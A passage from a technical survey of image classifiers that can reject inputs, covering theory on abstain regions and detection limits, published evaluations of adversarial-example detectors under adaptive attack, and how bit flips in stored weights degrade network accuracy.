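A designer can widen the band by raising the threshold. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, analyse this step for two classes with a fixed boundary between them. They call the set of inputs that the classifier rejects the abstain region, and define two errors:

- The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels wrongly or rejects.
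- The adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier labels wrongly and does not reject.

In the letters of the four-outcome table, the nominal error is e + n on clean inputs and the adversarial error is w on perturbed ones. Al Makdah et al. prove that enlarging the abstain region raises the nominal error by the share of clean inputs in the added area that the classifier used to label correctly, and lowers the adversarial error by the share of perturbed inputs there that it used to accept wrongly. This holds for any attack and any way of choosing the added area, as long as both kinds of input occur there.

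This result comes partly from the definitions. A clean input that the classifier labels wrongly counts as a nominal error even if the classifier rejects it, so rejecting ordinary mistakes earns no credit. A cost such as w + ρr does credit these rejections, and under it a moderate abstain region can improve results on clean inputs and under attack at the same time. The theorem therefore does not prove that rejection must make a classifier worse on clean data.

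It also leaves open how much the adversarial error falls for each unit of added nominal error, which depends on where the rejection region is enlarged. For single-number inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition for the best region: moving any of its edges slightly outward must reduce the adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. If one edge gave a larger reduction than another, the designer could move that edge out and the other in, lowering the adversarial error while keeping the nominal error the same. In their example with two exponential distributions, the nominal error ranges from 0.31 when no inputs are rejected to 1 when all are. Between those extremes, regions that satisfy the condition have a lower adversarial error than regions chosen arbitrarily.

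They then tested four classifiers on the MNIST handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. The limit on how fast a classifier's outputs could change with the input ranged from 5 for the smoothest to 300 for the steepest. All four showed the trade-off. In the steepest, the abstain region grew from nothing to only a tenth of the input space as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.95, and the rest of the growth came between 0.95 and 1. In the smoothest, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose. A steep network is confident nearly everywhere, so the threshold has almost no effect until it is close to 1. A given pixel budget ε also produces a larger shift B in a steep network.

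### Why detection can at most double the budget

The two-class model also shows that widening the band helps only up to a limit. Without a reject option, the network gives a wrong answer once B passes 4. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong acceptance takes a shift of 6.20. The designer can widen the band further, but if its edge passes z = 4, the network rejects the clean input too. The shift needed for a wrong acceptance therefore stays below 8, twice the limit without rejection.

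Tramèr proves a general version of this limit, using the robust error with detection, which counts rejections of clean inputs and wrong acceptances of altered ones. Take a detector, meaning any classifier that can reject, whose robust error with detection is β at distance ε. From it he builds a classifier that always answers and has a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

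1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If it finds none, it returns a random label.

If the detector is robust on a clean input x, it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier searches only within ε/2 of x̂, so every point it searches is within ε of x, and any label it finds is correct. The search always finds a label, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The new classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector is not robust.

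Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, in which the distance between valid messages determines how many errors a receiver can detect and how many it can correct. If 000 and 111 are the only valid messages, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The reverse also holds. Tramèr turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for distance ε, which rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to another input within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepted a mislabeled input at distance ε from a clean one, the classifier would also have to give the wrong label to the point halfway between them, where it is supposed to be robust. The drawback is that the detector also rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a decision boundary.

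### What the reduction implies for published detectors

The theorem can be used to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors of adversarial inputs, comparing the accuracy claimed for each at distance ε with that of the best known robust classifiers at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs was claimed to give 75% robust accuracy with detection at a straight-line distance of 2.9 between images. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance.

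When papers gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted their sum from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy with detection. Another CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of clean inputs, so its robust accuracy would be at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% at distance 4. The best known classifier reached 10% at distance 2. The detector's paper also reported tests on handwritten digits with an attack distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The attacker could therefore replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 papers had not tested an adaptive attack, and later work broke many of the detectors.

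Failing the check does not prove a claim false, because the new classifier has to search a neighbourhood of each input, which for a neural network is an intractable optimisation problem. An efficient detector could therefore exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr is sceptical because nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make a classifier robust. The evidence he cites suggests that robustness is limited by a shortage of training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. A detector that fails the check thus implies either a breakthrough in classification or a mistake in the evaluation, and he considers a mistake more likely.

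Rejection is still useful under the theorem because it can double the tolerable perturbation budget. Methods with mathematical guarantees come close to this gain. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and an efficient detector with a guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) puts the construction to practical use. Its defender sees the unlabelled test inputs before it finishes training, and it rejects inputs too close to a boundary. In theory, if the classes lie far enough apart for such a defender to tolerate a budget of ε without rejection, it could tolerate 3ε with rejection, although the algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier without rejection. Tramèr's theorem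 does not cover defenders that see the test inputs, but the result is not suspicious by his standard, because 73.9% is below the 79% he lists for ordinary classifiers at 4/255.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has either a universal attack or a defence. Either one attacker with computing budget S fools every defender whose budget is well below √S, or one defender with budget S withstands every attacker whose budget is well below √S. The defender must answer mostly correctly or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones, which is a weaker requirement than rejecting each input that would get a wrong label. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger. That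 proof concerns tasks with many valid answers per input, so it remains open whether classifiers that use a slow search like Tramèr's can be more robust than fast classifiers.

### Expected error under random bit flips

All these results concern altered inputs. For random bit flips in the weights, Bacellar and colleagues derive how far a neuron's output, the weighted sum y = Σ wᵢxᵢ of its inputs xᵢ, moves on average. They assume independent flips at a bit error rate of p, which turn y into y′. For weights stored as m-bit integers, the expected squared error is

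E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^m − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term is the random scatter. The squares of the changes that single flips can cause add up to 1 + 4 + 16 + … = (4^m − 1)/3 over all m bits. The second term is a bias, which arises because flips on average pull weights towards the middle of their range. These small pulls can add up across the inputs.

Floating-point weights behave much worse because of flips in the exponent. The expected squared error is enormous even though the derivation leaves out flips that produce infinity or "not a number". At a bit error rate of only 10⁻⁹, it is about 10⁶⁷ for a single weight of 0.5. Almost all of that comes from a flip that happens once in a billion runs, so the average does not describe a typical run.

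From such formulas, Bacellar and colleagues conclude that low precision, sparse connections, bounded activations and shallow networks all help.

The argument for low precision is strongest where it removes the exponent. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit integers barely reduces the error from bit flips if the weights still cover the same range of real values. The factor (4^m − 1)/3 falls from 21,845 to 85, but it is measured in squared quantisation steps. Each step is now 16 times as large, so the equivalent figure is 16² × 85 = 21,760. Binary weights, which are either −1 or +1, benefit in a different way, because every weight is as large as the format allows. At a bit error rate of 1%, the standard error is a fifth of the weight's size.

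Sparsity helps because a corrupted weight does no damage when its input is zero. With k active inputs, the scatter grows in proportion to k and the squared bias in proportion to k². Bacellar and colleagues also conclude that wide networks suffer more, since the squared bias outgrows the signal. But by their own account, the signal and the unsquared bias both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so the formula alone does not establish whether wider networks suffer more. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a floating-point network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, while one with 64 remained robust. A simpler explanation is that the larger network has about 813,000 weights and the smaller about 51,000, so on average about eight top exponent bits flip in the larger network and half a bit in the smaller.

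Activation functions determine how much of an error reaches the next layer. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a huge positive error passes through in full. A step function outputs only 0 or 1, which limits the error to 1, and its output is wrong only when bit flips change the sign of its input.

For depth, the derivation assumes that each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds an amount ν of its own. After L layers the total is

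ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L−1)))

With six layers, this comes to 1.33ν if λ = 0.5, 6ν if λ = 1 and 1,365ν if λ = 2. A shallow network is safer when layers amplify errors, but extra depth does little harm when layers dampen them.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues argue that lookup-table networks combine all four properties. Each neuron uses its K input bits as an address in a table of 2^K bits and outputs the bit stored there. The last layer counts votes for each class. A flipped table bit affects only one of the 2^K addresses, or one in 64 when K = 6. This fraction shrinks exponentially as K grows, but a larger table also has more bits that can flip. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance that the neuron reads a flipped bit for any given input is p, whatever the size of the table.

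Bacellar and colleagues tested these networks on two image collections, spoken keywords and machine sounds, with about 100 random fault patterns at each bit error rate. Floating-point networks collapsed at rates around 10⁻⁵, while binary ones remained usable up to about 10⁻³. At 10⁻³, 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks lost about 62% accuracy on average, and the lookup-table networks lost practically none. In a harsher comparison, standard convolutional networks did no better than guessing at a rate of 1%. The lookup-table networks lost 2% at a rate of 10% and 8% at a rate of 20%, and fell to guessing only at 50%. These are small tasks, and they acknowledge that lookup tables cannot yet replace large image or language networks.

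### Squared error and the rejection band

All these tests measured accuracy and gave the networks no reject option. The formulas cannot show how often a network would reject or wrongly accept an input, because the same squared error can lead to rejections, wrong acceptances or no harm. In the two-class model, Gaussian noise with σ = 2 has a mean squared error of 4 and causes 18.3% rejections and 0.1% wrong acceptances. A fault that shifts z by −20 in one run out of 100 has the same mean squared error but causes no rejections and 1% wrong acceptances. If the shift is +20 instead, the error is still 4 and every answer stays correct.

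The mean squared error gives an upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptances. A wrong acceptance requires a shift of at least 6.20, whose square is 38.4, so a mean squared error of 4 allows a rate of at most 4/38.4, or 10.4%. For floating-point weights, the mean squared error is too large for this bound to be useful.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A fault that shrinks z to less than 55% of its original value, without changing its sign, moves it into the band and causes a rejection. Random flips in a single layer of lookup tables should have roughly this effect. If each vote flips with probability p, the difference between two classes' vote counts shrinks on average to 1 − 2p times its original size. If z is proportional to that difference, it falls from 4 to 3.2 at a bit error rate of 10% and to 2.4 at 20%, and enters the rejection band at about 22.5%. With many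 tables voting, chance variation around these values is small, so a threshold should turn most of the damage into rejections.

The same arithmetic gives z = −4 when every bit flips, so the classifier accepts a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.982. Bacellar and colleagues observed inverted outputs at such extreme flip rates in networks with an odd number of layers. In networks with an even number, the inversions partly cancelled, which restored much of the accuracy.

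## Experiments with adversarial inputs

Random noise seldom moves a confidence score all the way across the rejection band, but an attacker searches for the few changes that do. In the two-class model, a wrong acceptance required a much larger shift than a rejection. Defences against adversarial inputs try to widen that gap, or add a check that still works once the score has crossed the band. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on small images, such as the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and the SVHN photographs of house numbers. Most of these studies count rejections, but often combine them with correct answers into a single figure.

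Many of the defences start from adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images paired with their correct labels.

### Distance from known examples

When an attack makes a network label a photograph of a dog "truck", the photograph's activations in the network's inner layers may still differ from those of real trucks. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples*, look for such differences in three layers. They train a separate classifier on each layer's activations, and its score for a class falls as an input moves away from that class's training examples. Another classifier combines the scores, and the system rejects any input whose highest combined score does not exceed a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of clean images. These rejections count as errors, so the system's accuracy on clean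 images is slightly lower than the undefended network's.

Their attack takes the rejection rule into account. It lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the strongest wrong class. They measured rejections directly, on 1,000 test images in each of five runs. Rejections rose at first as the perturbation grew, because slightly altered images lay far from every class. Under larger perturbations, images became hard to distinguish from training examples even in the inner layers, and the system could no longer detect them. Checking three layers instead of only the last made the decline more gradual.

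### How earlier detectors failed

Sotgiu and colleagues noted that any defence must fail if the attacker can change an image without limit, because the attacker can then replace it with a picture of something else. If accuracy stays above zero even then, the attack has probably failed to find some inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Their own result had this problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which Sotgiu co-wrote, showed that the original attack on deep neural rejection had stopped before it converged and had sometimes got stuck among rejected inputs. A corrected attack cut robust accuracy on 100 test images from 75% to 3%. The robust accuracy of another detector, by Yu and colleagues, fell from 77% to 1%. These figures do not list rejections separately, but rejections evidently counted as successes for the defence, because attempts that got stuck among rejected inputs had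 kept the original scores high. The corrected attacks must then have caused the detectors to accept and misclassify nearly every image.

Standard attack software cannot replace an attack designed around the rejection rule. One version of a widely used automatic attack left Yu and colleagues' detector at 68% because it did not evade the rule, while another version reduced the figure to 3%.

Some detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Stutz and colleagues tested two detectors that compare an image's activations with those of normal images. The Mahalanobis detector uses a statistical distance, and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector uses the spacing of an activation's nearest neighbours. The attacks manipulated only the network's class scores. The detectors' thresholds were set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Among attacked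 CIFAR-10 images that passed, the error rate was 94.1% with the Mahalanobis detector and 99.0% with local intrinsic dimensionality.

In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four detectors using the detectors' own scores: plain confidence, an energy score that uses all the logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and the output of a detector trained on activations. Across three image datasets, 97% to 100% of the successful attacks got past the detectors.

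### An extra class for rejected inputs

A network can also learn to reject inputs by assigning them to an extra "null" class. A classifier for ten kinds of object then has eleven outputs, and the system rejects an input when the null output is the largest. In one version, training counts an attacked image as handled well if the true class outscores the other real classes or the null class outscores the wrong classes.

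Chen and colleagues tested a simplified form of a 2021 method by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter. They trained the network against ordinary attacks instead of deriving mathematical guarantees, as the original method does. On CIFAR-10, the network rejected 2.1% of clean images and labelled 88.1% of the rest correctly. It rejected no clean images of digits or house numbers. Under adaptive attack at a budget of 8/255, its robust error with detection was 53.3%, compared with 52.4% for an adversarially trained network with no reject option.

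In this test, the error stayed at 53.3% when forced rejections also counted as mistakes, so the null class protected almost no images. The training objective may explain this, because another part of it rewards the network for giving attacked images their true label, which competes with assigning them to the null class. An earlier method with an abstain class, by Laidlaw and Feizi, also did poorly. When Pang and colleagues tested it with an ordinary 100-step attack on CIFAR-10, 51.7% of the labels the method accepted were correct, compared with 57.3% for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold.

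### Confidence that falls as the perturbation grows

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident everywhere within the attack budget. Just beyond the budget, the network is often still confident, and wrong. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues instead teach it to lose confidence as the perturbation grows, so that a fixed threshold can reject altered images. Half of each training batch is clean and half attacked. For an image altered by a distance d, with K classes, the target share for the true class is

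λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

and the other classes divide the rest equally. With ten classes, the target is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.10 at half the budget, where every class has practically the same share. The hope is that the low confidence will continue beyond the budget, where the network has seen no attacks.

On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the network made 10.1% errors without rejection. A threshold that rejected at most 1% of correct answers reduced this to 6.7%. An adversarially trained network made 16.6% and 15.5%. Stutz and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks that maximise the confidence in a wrong class, alongside ordinary ones, and kept the most damaging result for each image. These are the error rates among attacked images that could pass the threshold:

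| Pictures | Budget | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Digits | 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers | 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |

Neither network had trained against the larger budget in each pair. Calibrated training was meant to help most at that budget, and it did on digits and house numbers, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10. The rates don't show how many images the networks rejected.

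Later attacks were more successful against the method. Earlier results had already suggested that it was difficult to attack well. On house numbers, the best single run gave an error of 23.6%, while 84 runs together gave the 39.1% in the table. *Indicators of Attack Failure* reports that the network by Stutz and colleagues kept 90% robust accuracy under two automatic attacks. Both attacks failed on all ten images in a check with no limit on the perturbation, so the 90% reflected weak attacks.

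Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack that tries every wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, the attack reduced robust accuracy with detection from 43.7% to 27.7%. On house numbers at double that budget, it reduced accuracy from 62.3% to 9.1%, removing most of the apparent protection against larger attacks. On digits at the larger budget, accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 75.5%.

### Estimating the true class's share

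Pang and colleagues call the probability a network assigns to the true class its true confidence. Among inputs where the network's confidence in its chosen label is above one half, true confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. It is above one half when the label is right and below one half when the label is wrong, because the probabilities sum to one.

The threshold is necessary because, without it, a right answer could have a lower true confidence than a wrong one. This would happen if the right answer had a confidence of 0.30, and the wrong answer had a confidence of 0.35 while its true class had 0.32.

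A deployed system has no access to the true class, so it has to estimate the true confidence, which is the probability the network gives that class. Pang and colleagues add a second output A, between 0 and 1, and multiply the network's confidence in its predicted class by it. They train the product, called rectified confidence, to match the true confidence. The ideal A is 1 when the predicted class is right. If a network labels a dog "cat" with confidence 0.80 and gives "dog" 0.15, the ideal A is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19.

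The separation survives moderate errors in A if the confidence threshold is somewhat higher. Suppose A is between 0.9 times and 1.11 times its ideal value, and the threshold is 0.556:

- A right answer has a rectified confidence above 0.556 × 0.9 = 0.50.
- A wrong answer leaves the true class less than 0.444, so its rectified confidence is below 0.444 × 1.11 = 0.493.

No attack can then produce a wrong label that passes both tests, as long as A stays accurate on the attacked input. The guarantee depends entirely on this condition, and an attacker can look for inputs where A is wrong. In one experiment, only about half of the attacked images met the conditions of the proof. The main comparisons with other methods used rectified confidence without the paired threshold.

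The measured gain over plain confidence was small. With at most 5% of correct answers rejected, 86.9% of accepted labels were right on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, up from 86.5%. Under an ordinary 100-step attack on the label, 58.2% were right, up from 57.3%.

Pang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that target the label and the rejector together. One attack searched for the smallest change to an image that would get a wrong label accepted. This change was about 2.6 times as large as the one needed to change the label alone, but the ratio was almost the same for an energy-based detector. The test counted a wrong answer as accepted only if it scored above the median training image, which is a much stricter rule than one that rejects 5% of correct answers.

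AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks on the label, can give misleading results for a system that can reject inputs. Without rejection, accuracy was 48.6%. With rejection, 84.3% of accepted labels were correct. If the threshold rejected 5% of the correct answers, the system wrongly accepted about 9% of all images and caught five in six errors. However, AutoAttack returns the original clean image whenever it fails to change the label, so the rejector only had to separate clean images from attacked ones, which is easy. AutoAttack is also not designed to make wrong answers look trustworthy.

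### Rejecting when nearby predictions disagree

Chen and colleagues' method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short attack on every input, searching within a small radius for a point that the network labels differently. If it finds one, the system rejects the input. On CIFAR-10 the radius is 0.0055 (1.4/255) and the search takes ten steps, so each input requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. CPR needs no special training and can use any existing network, although Chen and colleagues used adversarially trained ones.

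Suppose the search were perfect and an image lay at a distance D from the nearest decision boundary. An attacker could force a rejection by moving the image D − 1.4/255 towards the boundary. A wrong acceptance would require a move of at least D + 1.4/255, because the altered image must lie at least 1.4/255 past the boundary. CPR thus creates a narrow rejection band around each boundary, as in Tramèr's proof but with a smaller radius.

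The adaptive attack against CPR looks for an image that has the same wrong label before and after the system's own search. It lowered robust accuracy with detection more than AutoAttack did. With an adversarially trained network, this accuracy was 60.7% under AutoAttack and 57.4% under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, and 64.2% and 56.7% on images of house numbers.

### The same attacks on every method

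Chen and colleagues also attacked the other methods with knowledge of their rejection rules. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean photographs and 1% of correctly classified digits, except for the null class, which has no threshold. The last row uses TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also rewards agreement between predictions on clean and attacked images. The last four columns give the robust error with detection:

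| Method | Accepted clean photographs labelled correctly | Clean photographs rejected | Photographs, 8/255 | Photographs, 16/255 | Digits, 0.3 | Digits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.8% | 0% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 15.3% | 100% |
| With a confidence threshold | 90.6% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89.5% | 8.4% | 100% |
| Null class | 88.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 90.5% | 13.5% | 100% |
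| Confidence-calibrated training | 93.2% | 9.1% | 72.3% | 91.2% | 16.8% | 24.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 89.4% | 12.1% | 51.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% |
| CPR, adversarial training | 89.1% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| CPR, TRADES | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.9% | 78.1% | 4.2% | 13.3% |

The rejected photographs include both errors and correct answers. These can be counted separately for CPR with adversarial training because it uses the same network as the first row. It accepted correct answers on 80.5% of all clean photographs, down from 84.8% in the first row. It therefore rejected correct answers on about 4.3% of the photographs and errors on 5.3%. The plain confidence threshold rejected correct answers on 6.1% and errors on 6.9%.

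The robust errors count rejected clean images as errors, so they overstate how often a wrong label is accepted, by at most the share of clean images rejected. With perturbations of up to 8/255, an attacker could therefore get a wrong label accepted on roughly 34% to 43% of photographs with CPR and adversarial training, and on 63% to 72% with confidence-calibrated training.

CPR's advantage on photographs is too large to be chance. The gap between rectified confidence and a plain threshold could be chance, because the standard error with 1,000 test images is about 1.6 points and each network was trained only once. In this comparison, rectified confidence had no measurable advantage over the score it was meant to improve. CPR's results also call for caution because its designers wrote the attacks used to test it. The same was true of deep neural rejection and confidence-calibrated training,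 and later attacks lowered the results of both.

### Verifiers and uncertainty scores in 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on attacked images that mislead the classifier and are hard for the verifier to judge. The system accepts the classifier's label only if the verifier gives that label a high enough probability. The system rejected 5.1% to 5.6% of clean images. The classifier's accuracy was 93.0% on CIFAR-10, 96.7% on house numbers and 74.3% on STL-10, another photograph collection.

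At a perturbation size of 8/255, 57.2%, 56.9% and 51.3% of the adaptive attacks that had already fooled the classifier also got past the verifier on the three datasets. Each attack targeted a wrong class fixed in advance, and an attacker free to choose the class should do at least as well. Training against adaptive attacks accounts for the improvement over older detectors. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, 53.8% of attacks got past the verifier with this training and 99.8% without it.

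The protection was weaker against a kind of attack not used in training. When the attack budget limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each pixel, 95.6% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether networks that resist attacks better are also better at rejecting inputs they would misclassify. They compared six established forms of adversarial training under the same conditions and measured the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which is the average rate of undetected failures. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with a lower rate of undetected failures. Many wrong labels had high enough confidence to be accepted at practical thresholds. To keep the risk at 5% under AutoAttack,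 three strong methods could accept only 18%, 23% and 26% of the images.

Their alternative, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Each class's share is its evidence plus 1, divided by the sum of these values over all classes. With ten classes, evidence of 90 for one class and none for the others gives that class a share of 0.91, whereas evidence of 10 gives 0.55. The system rejects an input when the shares are spread too evenly. Training penalises differences between the evidence for a clean image and the evidence for its attacked version.

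Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 70.3% for the best earlier method to 71.8%, and the area fell from 7.68 to 6.52. However, the main tests used AutoAttack and PGD aimed at the label. Given the experience with earlier detectors, the improvement still needs to be confirmed against attacks that also try to raise the classifier's confidence in wrong answers.

### Attacks that force a rejection

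Some attackers may want the classifier to reject inputs, for instance to stop a vehicle or overload the people who handle rejected cases. They only need to make a correct answer look doubtful, without changing the label.

Chen and colleagues searched for such perturbations and found confidence-calibrated training extremely vulnerable to them, as expected from its training target. For house numbers, Stutz and colleagues obtained a confidence threshold of about 0.6. The target probability for the true class falls below 0.6 once the perturbation exceeds 5.7% of the budget, less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

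When Chen and colleagues counted forced rejections as failures, perturbations of at most 5% of the budget made the network fail on every house number and every photograph. Saving an image in an ordinary file would round away changes that small, so an attacker who can only supply files would need larger ones. The experiment did not test changes in whole pixel-value steps.

CPR was much harder to force into needless rejections. When rejections forced within 10% of the budget counted as failures, its error rose only from 3.9% to 4.0% on digits and stayed at 43.3% on photographs. At the full budget, CPR lost this protection on digits. With the TRADES network, one search for forced rejections left only 0.4% of digits correctly labelled and accepted throughout, although 95.8% had resisted attempts to get a wrong label accepted. On photographs, the same network still gave correct, accepted labels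 for at least 45% of images under each search.

An attacker can also distort an uncertainty score without aiming for any particular decision. Sournac and colleagues train their network against perturbations that change its evidence as much as possible, whether or not the label changes. Training it against ordinary attacks on the label instead gave almost the same accuracy (71.3% compared with 71.5%) and a slightly lower average rate of undetected failures (6.38 compared with 6.67). Training against distorted evidence therefore brought no clear benefit, though their tests measured resistance to attacks on the label and could have missed a benefit against attacks on the score.

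The usual response to the concern that attackers can force rejections is that the surrounding system can handle a rejection but not an undetected error. A wave of forced rejections also raises the rejection rate, while successful wrong acceptances can leave it unchanged.

The digit experiments show when this reply holds. As before, a rejection counts as a loss of ρ and a wrong acceptance as a loss of 1. With changes of up to 0.4, an attacker could get a wrong label past the plain confidence threshold on every digit, for an average loss of 1. Confidence-calibrated training limits the loss to 0.245 + 0.755ρ, which is lower for any ρ below 1. With changes of up to 0.02, however, calibrated training does worse than the plain threshold if ρ is above about 0.09. The attacker can force it to reject 99.3% of the digits, for a loss of about 0.99ρ, while the plain threshold loses at most about 0.085.

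The fallback must also have enough capacity to handle the rejected cases. The calibrated network rejected 1.8% of clean digits, so a team with just enough people to review those would face about 55 times the work if an attacker forced a rejection on every digit where this was possible.

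## Fault injection: what bit flips do to the answers

A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every answer until someone reloads the network, whereas an adversarial image affects only the answer for that image. Most researchers who inject such faults record whether the top label changes, as the recent tool *TreeFI* (2026) does, and make the damaged network answer every input, so readers usually have to infer whether a confidence threshold would have rejected the wrong answers.

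### What one flip can do

Engineers long expected neural networks to tolerate damage, because deleting many weights or adding slight noise to them reduced accuracy only a little. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image network's 2.5 million parameters lowered its accuracy by at most 5%. Writers on this subject call this graceful degradation, meaning only that accuracy falls slowly, whatever answers replace the correct ones.

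Hong and his co-authors tested how far this tolerance extends to single bit flips. They took 19 image networks with 32-bit floating-point parameters, flipped one bit at a time and measured the relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Terminal Brain Damage (Hong et al., 2019) calls a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits causes a relative drop in accuracy of more than 10%. For a network with 80% accuracy, that means falling below 72%. Hong et al. tested every bit in eight small networks for handwritten digits. Doing the same for VGG16, with its 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the largest networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

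In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most networks had at least one parameter in which a single bit flip caused a drop of more than 90%.

A random flip is much less likely to do such damage, because most bits are harmless. If only the top exponent bit matters, about 1.3% of the bits in VGG16 can cause a serious loss when flipped, and 100 random flips have a 73% chance of hitting at least one such bit.

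The damage came almost entirely from exponent bits that changed from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues counted harmful flips by direction in five networks and found none from 1 to 0. Flips in the three bits below the top exponent bit rarely mattered because those bits are already 1 in most trained weights, and flipping them to 0 only shrinks the weight.

About half of the parameters were vulnerable because about half are positive. An enormous positive weight produces an enormous activation that outweighs all the others. An enormous negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which the ReLU function replaces with zero, so the error stops there. To check this explanation, the team trained a digit network with a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, and the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Negative weights were also vulnerable in the last layer of ordinary networks, where no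 ReLU follows.

Capping activations, by contrast, reduced the share of vulnerable parameters. In a digit network trained with every activation capped at 6, 1.4% of the parameters were vulnerable, and accuracy was the same as before. Adding that cap to AlexNet without retraining cut the vulnerable share from 47% to 3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 57% to 40%. Capping each layer separately, at its largest activation on clean images, left 5% of the parameters vulnerable without reducing accuracy.

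Making a network wider did not change the share of its parameters that were vulnerable. A digit classifier with layers twice as wide had four times as many parameters and four times as many vulnerable ones. This supports the simpler explanation that wide networks fail sooner at a given bit error rate because they contain more bits that can do serious damage.

### Integer weights under many flips

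Storing weights as 8-bit integers removes the exponent. In an 8-bit version of one digit-recognition network, Hong et al. found no vulnerable parameters among 62,600. They flipped one bit at a time, whereas a chip running at low voltage may have hundreds of thousands of flipped bits.

Stutz and colleagues tested that situation on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights. At a bit error rate of 1%, about 440,000 of its 44 million stored bits flip. They measured the error on 9,000 test images and averaged it over 50 random fault patterns:

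| 8-bit network | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits | 1.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| Also clipping all weights to ±0.1 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Clipping each layer separately instead | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Separate clipping and training with flips | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Robust quantisation changes how the network converts its weights to integers. Each layer gets its own range, which need not be symmetric around zero. The integers are unsigned, and the conversion rounds to the nearest integer instead of truncating. These changes hardly affect accuracy on an undamaged chip, but at a bit error rate of 0.5% they reduced the error from 24.8% to 11.3%. Using one range for the whole network was far worse, because a few large weights stretch the range for all the others and every flip becomes larger in proportion.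 At a bit error rate of only 0.05%, the error was 86.0% with a single range and 5.5% with a range per layer.

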